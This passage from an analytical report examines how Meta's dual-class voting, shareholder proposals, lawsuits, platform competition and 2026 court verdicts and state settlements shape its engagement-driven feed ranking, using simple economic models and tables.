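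Investors also used director elections to protest. Peggy Alford, who chairs the executive pay committee, received 86 per cent of all votes but only 56 per cent of those not cast by Zuckerberg. John Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings, received 45 per cent of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. At many companies, a director who fails to win a majority offers to resign. Elkann kept his seat because Zuckerberg's votes raised his total to 83 per cent.

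### The weak vote for child safety

Even without Zuckerberg's votes, the child-safety proposal won only 11 per cent support, although juries in two states had found against Meta in March over harm to young people. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), which argued for the proposal, says that earlier child-safety proposals won 56, 57, 54 and 59 per cent of independent votes from 2021 to 2024. These are Proxy Impact's own figures, and it campaigns for such proposals, but even a large error could hardly explain the fall.

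The wording probably explains part of the difference. Several of the earlier proposals asked Meta for targets and data on child safety, whereas this one concerned executive pay. Many fund managers leave the design of pay to a company's board, as Meta's board asked them to do here. American fund managers have also supported far fewer social proposals since 2021, but that alone is a less convincing explanation because the proposal on AI data use won three times as much support at the same meeting.

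Judging by the vote counts, the largest fund managers, Vanguard and BlackRock, probably opposed the child-safety proposal or abstained with most of their shares. The proposal received only 169 million votes in favour. Vanguard's group reported owning 200 million Meta shares at the end of 2025, so it cannot have voted all of them in favour unless it had sold many by May. BlackRock's 6.6 per cent of the company is about 168 million shares, so if it had voted all of them in favour, it would have cast nearly every vote the proposal received.

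On equal voting rights, by contrast, shareholders other than Zuckerberg cast only 229 million votes against the proposal. Vanguard and BlackRock together hold more votes than that, so if both voted all their shares, they cannot both have opposed it. Fund managers can support equal voting rights at every company as a general policy, without studying Instagram.

The French asset manager Comgest, one of the smaller investors, said before the vote that it would support the child-safety proposal, according to PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta*. The proposal's sponsors together held more than $800 million of Meta stock, or about 1.3 million votes at $616 a share. That is less than 1 per cent of the votes the proposal received. A saver with $100,000 in Vanguard's fund owns fewer than three Meta shares through it, and Vanguard normally casts the votes.

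In 2022 a shareholder proposal asked Meta to report on how putting its own profit ahead of healthy social systems might threaten diversified shareholders' returns. The board opposed it, citing about $5 billion in safety spending. McRitchie's complaint compared this sum with the $44 billion Meta spent on share buybacks in 2021.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes. A 2022 proposal that the company report more about how its algorithms work won about a fifth of all votes, though the report would have cost Alphabet very little. If the founders opposed it, roughly 40 per cent of the other votes were in favour, so it lacked majority support even among outside investors.

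### New limits on proposals

Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. That February, its staff gave companies more room to exclude proposals that concern a small part of the business or its day-to-day running. In November the staff said they would stop reviewing most exclusions until the following autumn. A company could then exclude a proposal by stating that it had a reasonable basis to do so, and the shareholder's main remedy was to sue. Meta still put ten shareholder proposals to a vote in May 2026.

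An older rule may do more to keep child safety off Meta's ballot. Under thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may exclude a proposal if shareholders have recently voted on the same subject and support was below 5 per cent after one vote, 15 per cent after two, or 25 per cent after three or more. The founder's votes count towards these percentages. With Zuckerberg casting 69 per cent of the votes, a proposal needs the following support from everyone else:

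| Earlier votes on the subject | Required share of all votes | Required share of votes other than Zuckerberg's |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 16% |
| Two | 15% | 49% |
| Three or more | 25% | 81% |

The child-safety pay proposal received 3.4 per cent, so Meta can exclude similar proposals for the next three years. A proposal on a subject that comes up regularly would need support from at least four-fifths of the other voters just to return to the ballot. The proposal for equal votes narrowly met that threshold in 2026.

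Meta was also considering a move from Delaware to a state more favourable to controlling founders, such as Nevada, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek summary of reports by the Financial Times and the Associated Press. Texas now lets listed companies based there require a shareholder to own $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the company before making a proposal.

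### The plan for non-voting shares

In October 2026 Meta's board approved a plan that would let Zuckerberg sell up to half of his stake and keep all of his votes. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, but they become ordinary Class A shares with one vote when he sells them. At present he could sell x million of his 342 million shares before his votes fell to half of the total, where

10 × (342 − x) = 2,201 + x

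and 2,201 million is the number of votes that everyone else has. This gives x = 111, or about a third of his holding.

Under the plan, every shareholder would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they already own. Zuckerberg could sell all of his Class C shares and still have 60.8 per cent of the votes, while his stake in the company would fall from 13.5 to 6.7 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that he could immediately sell a fifth of them, for nearly $24 billion as estimated in the lawsuits, and that restrictions would apply to the rest.

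Meta says it needs the new shares to raise money for AI. It planned to sell $60 billion of them on the market, CNA reported. Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Meta's internal forecasts suggest it could need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Raising the $60 billion by selling ordinary Class A shares instead, at $616 each, would lower Zuckerberg's share of the votes by only one percentage point. If he kept all of his own shares, he would still have half the votes after Meta had sold about $750 billion of Class A shares. The need for capital therefore explains the plan poorly if Meta raises only $60 billion, but better if the larger forecasts are right.

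By 27 October, union funds and other shareholders had brought a proposed class action to stop the plan, as Rutz (2026) reported for Law360. Ten suits followed in all, and the leading plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, and the Danish pension company PFA. They allege that the directors breached their duties by giving in to pressure from Zuckerberg, and that the plan mainly serves his private interests. Meta denies this and says it will defend the plan in court.

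Meta wanted a full trial before 19 January 2027, when the plan was due to take effect. On 4 November the court instead scheduled a January hearing on whether to block the plan temporarily (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). In a filing on 18 November, Meta promised not to issue the shares while the case continued. The trial is due to begin on 19 April 2027. Meta may still amend its charter in January to create the new class of shares, so the plan is only paused. In 2017 Meta dropped a similar plan shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

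The funds have a much stronger legal position than McRitchie had, because they can point to a conflict between Zuckerberg and the company's other shareholders. He would gain cash and keep control, while they might receive nothing in return. A court can weigh that conflict without estimating what Instagram costs the economy.

The plan also matters for the feed, though the plaintiffs do not base their case on that. A 12 per cent fall in Meta's share price would cost Zuckerberg about $25 billion today. If he had sold half his stake, the same fall would cost him half as much, and he would presumably have invested the proceeds elsewhere. He would then have less to lose from a safer ranking and slightly more reason to care about the rest of the economy, but fines and lawsuits against Meta would also cost him less. If the pension funds win, he will keep his present shares, votes and control over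 the ranking.

### Suits over concealment

When a harm becomes public and the share price falls, investors can sue the company for misleading them. In November 2021, after Frances Haugen's disclosures, Ohio's attorney-general sued Facebook on behalf of the state's public employees' pension fund and other shareholders. He alleged that the company had misled the public about its products' effects on children and that investors had lost more than $100 billion.

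To win a securities fraud lawsuit, shareholders must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. For example, a fund that bought 1,000 shares at $340 could claim $20,000 if the price would have been $320 had the company been honest (both prices are invented). The claim depends on what the company said about the feed. Facebook's internal research reportedly found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. If Facebook had published that research and left the ranking as it was, investors would have had no such claim.

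The company pays any damages, so the cost falls on its current shareholders. An index fund that bought a few shares while the price was too high, but held many others throughout, may pay about as much as it receives, even before lawyers' fees. A company can also protect itself against a suit without making the feed safer, either by adding general warnings about young users to its investor reports, as Meta now does, or by commissioning less research that might leak.

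### Suits over failed oversight

In a derivative suit, by contrast, shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Some of these suits allege that directors failed in their duty of oversight. Directors breach this duty if they set up no system for checking that the company obeys the law, or if they consciously ignore signs that it does not. Such claims are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

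The largest test at Meta was about privacy. In 2012 Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to protect users' data. After it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users, the company paid a $5 billion fine in 2019. Pension funds with small holdings then sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders. Reporter.gr's *Συμβιβασμός Ζούκερμπεργκ και στελεχών της Meta για αγωγή 8 δισ. δολαρίων* describes their allegations that the directors had completely failed to supervise compliance with the 2012 agreement, and that Zuckerberg and Sandberg had knowingly run the company as an illegal data-gathering business. The funds wanted eleven defendants to repay the company's fines and legal costs, about $8 billion, out of their own money. The defendants denied the claims.

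The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement on its second day, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had testified. By then, the shareholders' expert had described gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy policies but would not say whether they violated the agreement. A later court filing put the settlement at $190 million, about 2 per cent of what the shareholders had sought. According to LiFO, a person who knew about the negotiations told the Financial Times that the directors' liability insurance would probably cover the cost. If it did, the defendants paid very little of their own money.

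Suits of this kind can change how a company supervises itself. In 2025 Alphabet settled one over antitrust violations by promising to spend $500 million on legal compliance over ten years. Such suits could also become more relevant to ranking as governments regulate feeds. In August 2026 Meta accepted limits on teenage use in its settlement with American states. If Meta's directors knowingly let the company break those limits, shareholders could bring the same kind of claim as the one about the 2012 agreement. They would have no comparable basis for a claim over an ordinary ranking decision that breaks no law.

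### Eisner's suit of November 2026

The newest case does deal with ranking, and it combines claims about misleading statements with claims about harm to the company. Matt Eisner, a shareholder, filed it in a federal court in California on 17 November 2026. The 656-page complaint names Zuckerberg and 25 other Meta leaders, according to Playtech.ro's *Mark Zuckerberg, dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Forbes article. Eisner alleges that the leaders publicly said the algorithms encouraged meaningful interactions, although the company had designed them to favour even toxic behaviour if it kept people active. He also accuses Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of keeping hidden like counts optional despite research showing that hiding them reduced harmful comparisons. He also alleges that the leaders ignored "predatory criminal activity", as Berg reported. No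 court has tested any of these claims.

Eisner alleges that Meta was harmed financially, through the August settlement with the states and through purchases of its own shares. If misleading statements had raised the share price, Meta paid too much for those shares. It spent $25.6 billion on them in the first nine months of 2021. If the price was 5 per cent too high (a hypothetical figure), Meta overpaid by about $1.2 billion, which went to the shareholders who sold. This calculation does not include the harm the feed did to users.

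In October 2024 the federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed a similar suit by Eisner because Eisner had not adequately shown that Meta's alleged omissions caused an economic loss. Eisner can now cite a much larger loss, the settlement worth about $17 billion, but he still has to connect it to what Meta's leaders told investors.

As in 2024, he wants the court to order corrected statements and block the annual meeting until Meta publishes them. Meta could comply by telling shareholders more about how its ranking works and what its research has found. It could then hold the meeting, where Zuckerberg would still have most of the votes, and leave the ranking unchanged.

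## Competition between platforms, and platforms without public shareholders

Even if outside shareholders won control of Meta, they might keep its engagement-driven feeds for fear of losing users and advertisers to TikTok or YouTube. Any other owner would face the same threat. If competition is the main reason platforms keep ranking by engagement, a rule that applied to every platform could achieve much more than changing the incentives of one company's founder, staff or investors, which would have little effect.

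### A game between two platforms

Suppose platforms A and B each earn $100 a year with engagement-driven ranking. Each can keep it or restrain itself by switching to a less engaging feed. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- L is the income a platform loses if it restrains itself alone.
- D is the fraction of that loss that goes to the other platform. A platform avoids this part of the loss if its rival restrains itself too.
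- g is what a platform gains from restraint, for example through lower legal costs.

A platform that acts alone earns 100 − L + g, while its rival earns 100 + D × L. If both restrain themselves, each earns 100 − (1 − D) × L + g. The table uses L = 10, D = 0.6 and g = 6, with A's income first in each cell:

| | B keeps its ranking | B restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its ranking | 100, 100 | 106, 96 |
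| A restrains itself | 96, 106 | 102, 102 |

If B keeps its ranking, A earns $100 by keeping its own and $96 by restraining itself. If B restrains itself, A earns $106 by keeping its ranking and $102 by restraining itself too. A is therefore better off keeping its ranking whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both keep their rankings and earn $100 each, although each would earn $102 if both restrained themselves.

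Competition is the obstacle only when

(1 − D) × L < g < L

which here means when g is between 4 and 10. If g is 2, joint restraint leaves each platform with $98, so both would lose money even under a binding agreement. If g is 12, each platform gains by acting alone and needs no agreement.

Real platforms make this choice again and again, so each could restrain itself for as long as the other did. A platform that broke this arrangement would gain $4 in the first year and, once its rival responded, lose $2 in every later year. Sticking to the arrangement pays if a dollar next year is worth at least 67 cents today, which is true for most companies. But each platform would have to notice quickly when the other cheated, which is hard because companies change their ranking often and mostly in secret. A third platform could also take users from both, and competitors who agree to make their products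 less attractive risk breaking antitrust law. A court or legislature can impose the same limits on every platform, and the August 2026 settlement ties some of Meta's terms to TikTok and YouTube.

### Where the lost time goes

The best estimates of D for Meta come from an experiment in which Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid some users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phones for four weeks. About 6,300 people took part, half of them in control groups. The payments cut Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35. The lost time went to:

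| | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time off the phone, including other devices | 39% | 29% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |

TikTok and YouTube together gained 29 per cent of the time that people cut from Instagram. Assume that income follows time and that Instagram would lose 10 per cent of both if it removed its ranking while its rivals kept theirs, as the 2020 trial suggested. If TikTok and YouTube removed theirs too, Instagram would still lose about 7 per cent. Competition from these two apps would then be the obstacle only if removing the ranking also brought Instagram gains worth between 7 and 10 per cent of its income. With smaller gains, it would lose money even if both rivals did the same.

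Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in an antitrust case in which the company wanted to show that it had many competitors, but in their figures TikTok and YouTube together received less than half of the diverted time. Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, found a similar pattern when he blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. Participants moved to several kinds of app, but also spent substantially more time away from screens.

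Both experiments probably understate what a rival would gain if a platform changed its feed for everyone. The participants' friends and favourite creators stayed where they were, but a platform-wide change might lead some of them to leave, making the rival more attractive. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, tested this in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok. They asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. People tended to value all three apps more if everyone lost TikTok than if they gave it up alone. Snapchat looked like a substitute for TikTok only when everyone had to leave TikTok.

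The same researchers followed more than 800 students at the University of Chicago who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. If D were 86 per cent and all the apps that gained this time joined in, Instagram would lose only 1.4 per cent of its income, instead of the 10 per cent it would lose by acting alone. Competition would then be a much more important obstacle. But the students had volunteered and there was no control group, so the 86 per cent is much less reliable than the 29 per cent.

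Neither figure comes from a change in ranking. People who want an engaging video feed and no longer find one on Instagram might be more likely to open TikTok than people whom researchers pay to stop using Instagram.

### How advertisers respond

A rival can also earn more without gaining any user time if advertisers move their money to it and bid up its prices. Donati and Fong (2025), in *Why a TikTok Ban Would Boost Meta's Ad Prices*, found that advertising prices on Facebook and Instagram rose by 10 per cent when TikTok shut down in the United States for about 14 hours in January 2025, and stayed higher for the following week. The number of advertisements people saw hardly changed. Larger advertisers increased their daily spending on Meta by about two-thirds and smaller ones by 26 per cent, though many of the smaller ones cut back again when TikTok returned.

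In the game, D can therefore be larger for revenue than for time. But a shutdown forces advertisers to leave, while a platform with a newest-first feed would still have most of its audience to sell. An advertiser that reaches 10 per cent fewer people there has a reason to move some of its budget, but not all of it.

### Users who would prefer that everyone left

Users can face a similar dilemma. A student may dislike Instagram but use it because her friends do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) calls a product a trap if active users would prefer it not to exist.

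They ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, first asking how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to leave together. The researchers had told them that they might have to act on their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for users of each app:

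| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

According to the last row, the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had the apps, although the first row alone would suggest that the apps make these students better off. Among users who wished their app did not exist, 76 per cent of those on Instagram named fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40 per cent of those on TikTok.

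The averages don't show how much users disagreed. More than half of Instagram's users put a positive value on having it on campus. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile, since 60 per cent of its users gave it a negative value in the experiment but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. College students may feel more pressure to keep up with their friends than older users do. Leonardo Bursztyn also runs Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

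The experiment weakens the claim that users would quickly abandon a platform that made its feed less engaging. If they stay mainly because their friends are there, they would have the same reason to stay after the feed became duller, at least until their friends started to leave. The experiment also weakens the companies' argument that people's continued use shows the product is good for them. However, it was about whole platforms, and someone who wishes Instagram did not exist might still prefer its ranked feed to an unranked one.

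Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would help these users, because each platform could still put pressure on people who stayed away. They prefer different default settings for notifications and rules against features that make non-users feel left out.

### Meta's turn to Reels

Meta responded to TikTok by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's antitrust case, Meta copied TikTok to keep users on its own apps. TikTok had shown that an algorithm could hold people's attention with videos from strangers. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of their time on Instagram watching Reels.

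The court ruled for Meta in November 2025 and found that TikTok and YouTube "compete fiercely" with it, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reported. The Federal Trade Commission filed a notice of appeal in January 2026. The ruling supports the competition explanation, though users who switch between apps that all rank by engagement might not leave one that stopped doing so.

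Reels at first earned less per minute than the rest of Instagram. Let q be the income from a minute of Reels as a fraction of the income from a minute of the ordinary feed, and c the fraction of Reels time that people would otherwise have spent on that feed. Each minute of Reels then changes revenue by

q − c

measured in minutes of ordinary feed income. With invented values of 0.4 for q and 0.6 for c, every minute of Reels loses Meta as much as a fifth of a minute on the feed earns. Reels stops losing money when q reaches 0.6.

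In July 2022, Meta (2022) told investors that faster growth in Reels was displacing revenue. Zuckerberg said the company could reduce this loss by promoting Reels less, but that this would be "worse for our products and business longer term". In October, Meta (2022) put the loss at more than $500 million a quarter, or about 1.8 per cent of its revenue, and expected it to fade within 12 to 18 months. A year later, the company said that Reels no longer reduced its revenue.

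Meta's shares fell by more than 20 per cent the day after its October 2022 results. The fall is weak evidence about Reels, because profit had also halved and costs had risen by 19 per cent (Westenhaver, 2022). An analyst quoted in the same report worried that Meta was spending too much outside its main business. Losing $500 million a quarter on Reels for 18 months would total $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of Meta's value of roughly $350 billion before the results. Reels was also only one of several worries when the shares fell in February 2022. In 2023 the shares nearly tripled while Reels kept growing, although Meta also cut thousands of jobs that year.

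The episode is therefore poor evidence of what investors punish, but it shows that fear of investors did not stop Meta from accepting a short-term loss. This was easier because Zuckerberg controls the votes, and a chief executive whom shareholders could fire might have been more cautious.

Meta had shelved Project Daisy, which hid like counts, in 2020 after it cost 1 per cent of advertising revenue in tests, yet it accepted a larger quarterly loss on Reels. The most obvious difference is that Reels raised engagement and Meta expected revenue to follow, whereas hiding like counts lowered both and might have reduced revenue permanently. One per cent of Facebook's 2020 advertising revenue was about $840 million, so a lasting loss of that size would exceed $3 billion within four years. Meta seems to have been much more willing to give up revenue for attention it could sell later than for users'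 well-being.

### Platforms with different owners

TikTok had no public shareholders when it pushed Meta into this change. If listed companies rank by engagement because of pressure from the stock market, platforms with other owners should rank differently. The main cases are:

| Platform | Owners | Main income | Decision on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Elon Musk and private investors from 2022 | Advertising | Opened on the ranked feed by default from 2023 |
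| TikTok | ByteDance; in the United States, a joint venture since 2026 | Advertising | Kept its recommendation system under the new American owners |
| Pinterest | Public shareholders | Advertising | Gave more weight to what people save |
| Bluesky | Founders, staff and private investors | Investors' money | Let users choose their feeds |
| Mastodon | Non-profit organisation | Donations | Shows followed accounts newest first |

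Musk took Twitter private in October 2022. In January 2023 it began opening on the ranked "For You" feed, but after complaints it let users return to the feed they had last viewed. Musk has said the platform should maximise "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time people are glad to have spent, but the code X published in 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

X is a useful case because Musk made other decisions that drove advertisers away. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. An owner who could accept that loss could probably have afforded a newest-first default, so he may have kept the ranking for other reasons, such as its influence or a belief that users liked it. X still needed money because Musk's purchase had left it with about $13 billion of debt. His AI company xAI bought X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February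 2026. SpaceX was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so X is evidence about private ownership only for the years before that.

ByteDance was privately owned when it built TikTok around engagement-driven ranking. Users spend more than 70 per cent of their time on the app in the For You feed. In a 2024 lawsuit, Kentucky alleged that TikTok had changed its ranking to show people it considered unattractive less often, despite the possible harm to young users. TikTok said the state had quoted misleadingly from outdated documents.

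A national security law later forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business. American and other investors own most of the joint venture that took it over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, but did not say it would replace the system with a plainer feed. Oracle is a listed company, so index funds now have a small indirect stake in TikTok.

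Pinterest, where people collect pictures and ideas, has been publicly traded since 2019. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, says that it trains its ranking on what people deliberately save as well as what they look at longest. A save is still a form of engagement, but it usually takes more thought than watching a shocking video. Pinterest reported 600 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, so this choice has not stopped it from growing. The choice may also suit Pinterest's business better than Instagram's, because a person who saves a picture of a lamp may soon want to buy one.

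Since 2023, Bluesky has let users choose among feeds, including ones other people built. Some feeds rank posts by popularity and others show the newest first. Bluesky had about 40 million registered accounts in late 2025. Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, has fewer than a million active users a month. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators could push larger platforms in Mastodon's direction. Bluesky and Mastodon are tiny next to Instagram, but they started much later than Facebook or Twitter, and Mastodon is harder to join, so their size is weak evidence that people reject feeds they can control.

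### What follows from the comparison

X and TikTok's American business are the most informative cases because their owners changed while the apps stayed much the same. Both kept engagement-driven ranking, so public shareholders and pension funds cannot be the whole reason platforms use it. Pinterest's choice is weaker evidence that a listed company has some freedom to reward other behaviour.

People still have financial stakes in privately owned platforms. ByteDance pays its staff partly in shares, and X had lenders to repay. Some savers owned a little of X through Fidelity funds open to the public. Comparing public and private platforms therefore provides very little evidence about whether founders and staff would behave differently with no money at stake, since they had plenty at stake in both.

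In the table, feed design matches source of income more closely than ownership. The three platforms that depend on advertising all use engagement to choose what people see, while the other two offer a newest-first feed or a choice of feeds. This fits the idea that the advertising business matters more than who owns the shares. But Bluesky and Mastodon also attracted people who wanted an alternative to Twitter's ranking, and neither has had to replace billions of dollars in advertising income. Bluesky's investors will eventually want a return, and if it starts selling advertisements, its feeds will be a better test of whether advertising matters more than ownership.

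## Verdicts, settlements and laws that force a change

Advertising-funded platforms have ranked content by engagement under very different owners, so pressure to stop usually has to come from outside the company. Courts can make harmful ranking expensive, and legislatures can ban it or require platforms to let users turn it off.

### When a penalty changes the decision

A company that cares only about profit changes its feed when

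(q₀ − q₁) × F + T > C

F is the penalty the company risks, q₀ is the chance of paying it if the feed stays as it is, and q₁ is the chance if the feed changes. T is the value of the trust that the change preserves among users and advertisers, and C is all the profit the company gives up. All sums are in today's money.

Even a huge penalty can therefore have no effect on the feed. If a court will fine the company $20 billion for what it did five years ago, regardless of what it does now, q₀ and q₁ are equal and the fine gives the company no reason to change the feed.

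The earlier valuation of Meta gives a rough figure for C. On the same assumptions, permanently losing 1 per cent of revenue would lower the company's value by about $32 billion.

The table also assumes that changing the feed lowers the chance of a penalty from 60 to 10 per cent, and that T is zero. The smallest penalty that would work is then C / 0.5. The second row assumes that American teenagers bring in 3 per cent of revenue (an invented figure) and would spend 10 per cent less time without ranking, as Instagram's users did in the 2020 trial.

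| Change to the feed | Revenue lost | Value lost (C) | Penalty needed (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one weak signal | 0.1% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Remove ranking for American teenagers | 0.3% | $9 billion | $19 billion |
| Hide like counts for everyone | 1% | $32 billion | $63 billion |
| Remove ranking for everyone | 10% | $315 billion | $630 billion |

The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, so a threatened penalty of $6 billion is believable, but one of $630 billion is not. Liability could plausibly make Meta drop a harmful ranking signal or protect teenagers, but it is very unlikely to make it give up ranking altogether.

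Lost trust probably adds little pressure to change. In July 2020 more than a thousand advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech, but its revenue that quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. Users also find it hard to leave when their friends stay.

Delay weakens the threat further. The states began investigating Instagram in 2021 and sued in 2023, and Meta will still be paying them in the mid-2030s. At 5 per cent interest, a $20 billion penalty due in ten years costs the company only about $12 billion today.

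### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Until 2026, companies had almost no verdicts from which to estimate q₀ and F. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a girl's mental health by negligently designing their products. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube's owner Google $1.8 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

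The $4.2 million verdict against Meta equals about eleven minutes of its revenue, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Paying that amount in 3,000 cases would total $12.6 billion, enough on the table's assumptions to make Meta drop a weak signal. If it lost only a quarter of those cases, the total would be about $3 billion, which is too little. One verdict is a poor guide to later awards, because they will vary with each person's injuries.

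Also in March, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled users about the safety of young people on its apps and ordered it to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties. After a second phase of the trial, on public nuisance, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million. The money would go into a fund for teenagers' mental health, as Mint's *Meta Platforms ordered to pay $25 billion* explains. Meta also had to introduce protections for teenage users in the state. It is challenging these judgments too.

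New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the two awards come to roughly $440 per resident. At that rate, the total for the whole country would be about $150 billion. Other states could hardly count on the same rate, because their laws and juries differ and the awards may not survive appeal. But it makes their claim that Meta faced penalties in the hundreds of billions more plausible.

The $25 billion order of October 2026 came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and deception. Jurors had found more than 43 million violations of a law that allows up to $5,000 for each, so Judge Francis Mathew could have ordered Meta to pay up to $219 billion. The state's lawyers had asked for between $35 billion and $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

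Given the inequality, this argument seems incomplete. A penalty for past statements about privacy can lower Meta's share price, but it gives the company a reason to change its ranking only if Meta expects similar penalties for its future conduct.

### What Meta agreed with the states

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to make young people use them compulsively, had misled the public about the risks, and had illegally collected data on children under 13. The two sides settled eight days later, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

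According to Meta and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 in the participating states will get:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, which only a parent can lift;
- a block on both apps from midnight to 6 am, except for direct messages;
- no notifications during school hours, except for direct messages and alerts about safety or security;
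- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes in a day;
- no visible counts of likes and reactions;
- the option of a non-personalised feed, and of turning off videos that play automatically.

Personalised ranking therefore stays on unless a teenager turns it off or a parent requires the plainer feed. Meta must remind teenagers of the option from time to time. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) describes prompts with clear options to turn off both autoplay and the personalised feed. These prompts could lead many more teenagers to use the options, since many people never look for such settings.

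The states won a much stronger term on like counts, which Meta will hide automatically for teenagers in most American states. Meta had refused to make that change for all users after its tests showed a loss of 1 per cent of advertising revenue. Limiting it to these teenagers costs the company far less.

An independent auditor will report to the states every year for five years on whether Meta complies. If it does not, the states can ask the court to hold it in contempt, California's attorney-general, Rob Bonta, told reporters, according to The Standard's *Meta settlement puts social media industry on notice* (2026). The threat of contempt matters more to Meta's future decisions than the guaranteed payments, which it owes whatever it does to the feed.

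### Why some reports say $17 billion and others $18 billion

Meta puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years and counts 52 attorneys-general, including Texas's. The states leave out Texas in their announcements, so they count 51 and give a total of $17.1 billion. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) explains that Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion. Adding the two deals gives Meta's figure.

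About 70 per cent of Meta's total, or $12.7 billion, is guaranteed. Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Meta's announcement says each company must match "the 30% figure", which would mean $5.3 billion each, but *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the two companies as splitting that amount.

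According to Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion*, the $17.1 billion includes $459 million for older claims about Cambridge Analytica, which have nothing to do with teenagers.

### What the payments cost Meta

If Meta pays the full $18 billion, the cost averages $1.8 billion a year. That is 0.9 per cent of its 2025 revenue, close to the "1% tax" in the title of Rossini's *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). It is also 2.2 per cent of that year's $83 billion operating profit, or eight days' worth. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) puts the cost at roughly ten days of profit, which fits a profit after tax of about $60 billion.

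Spreading the payments over a decade lowers their cost in today's money. If Meta pays the guaranteed $12.7 billion in ten equal instalments, they are worth about $9.8 billion now at a 5 per cent interest rate, close to the $9.9 billion charge Meta recorded.

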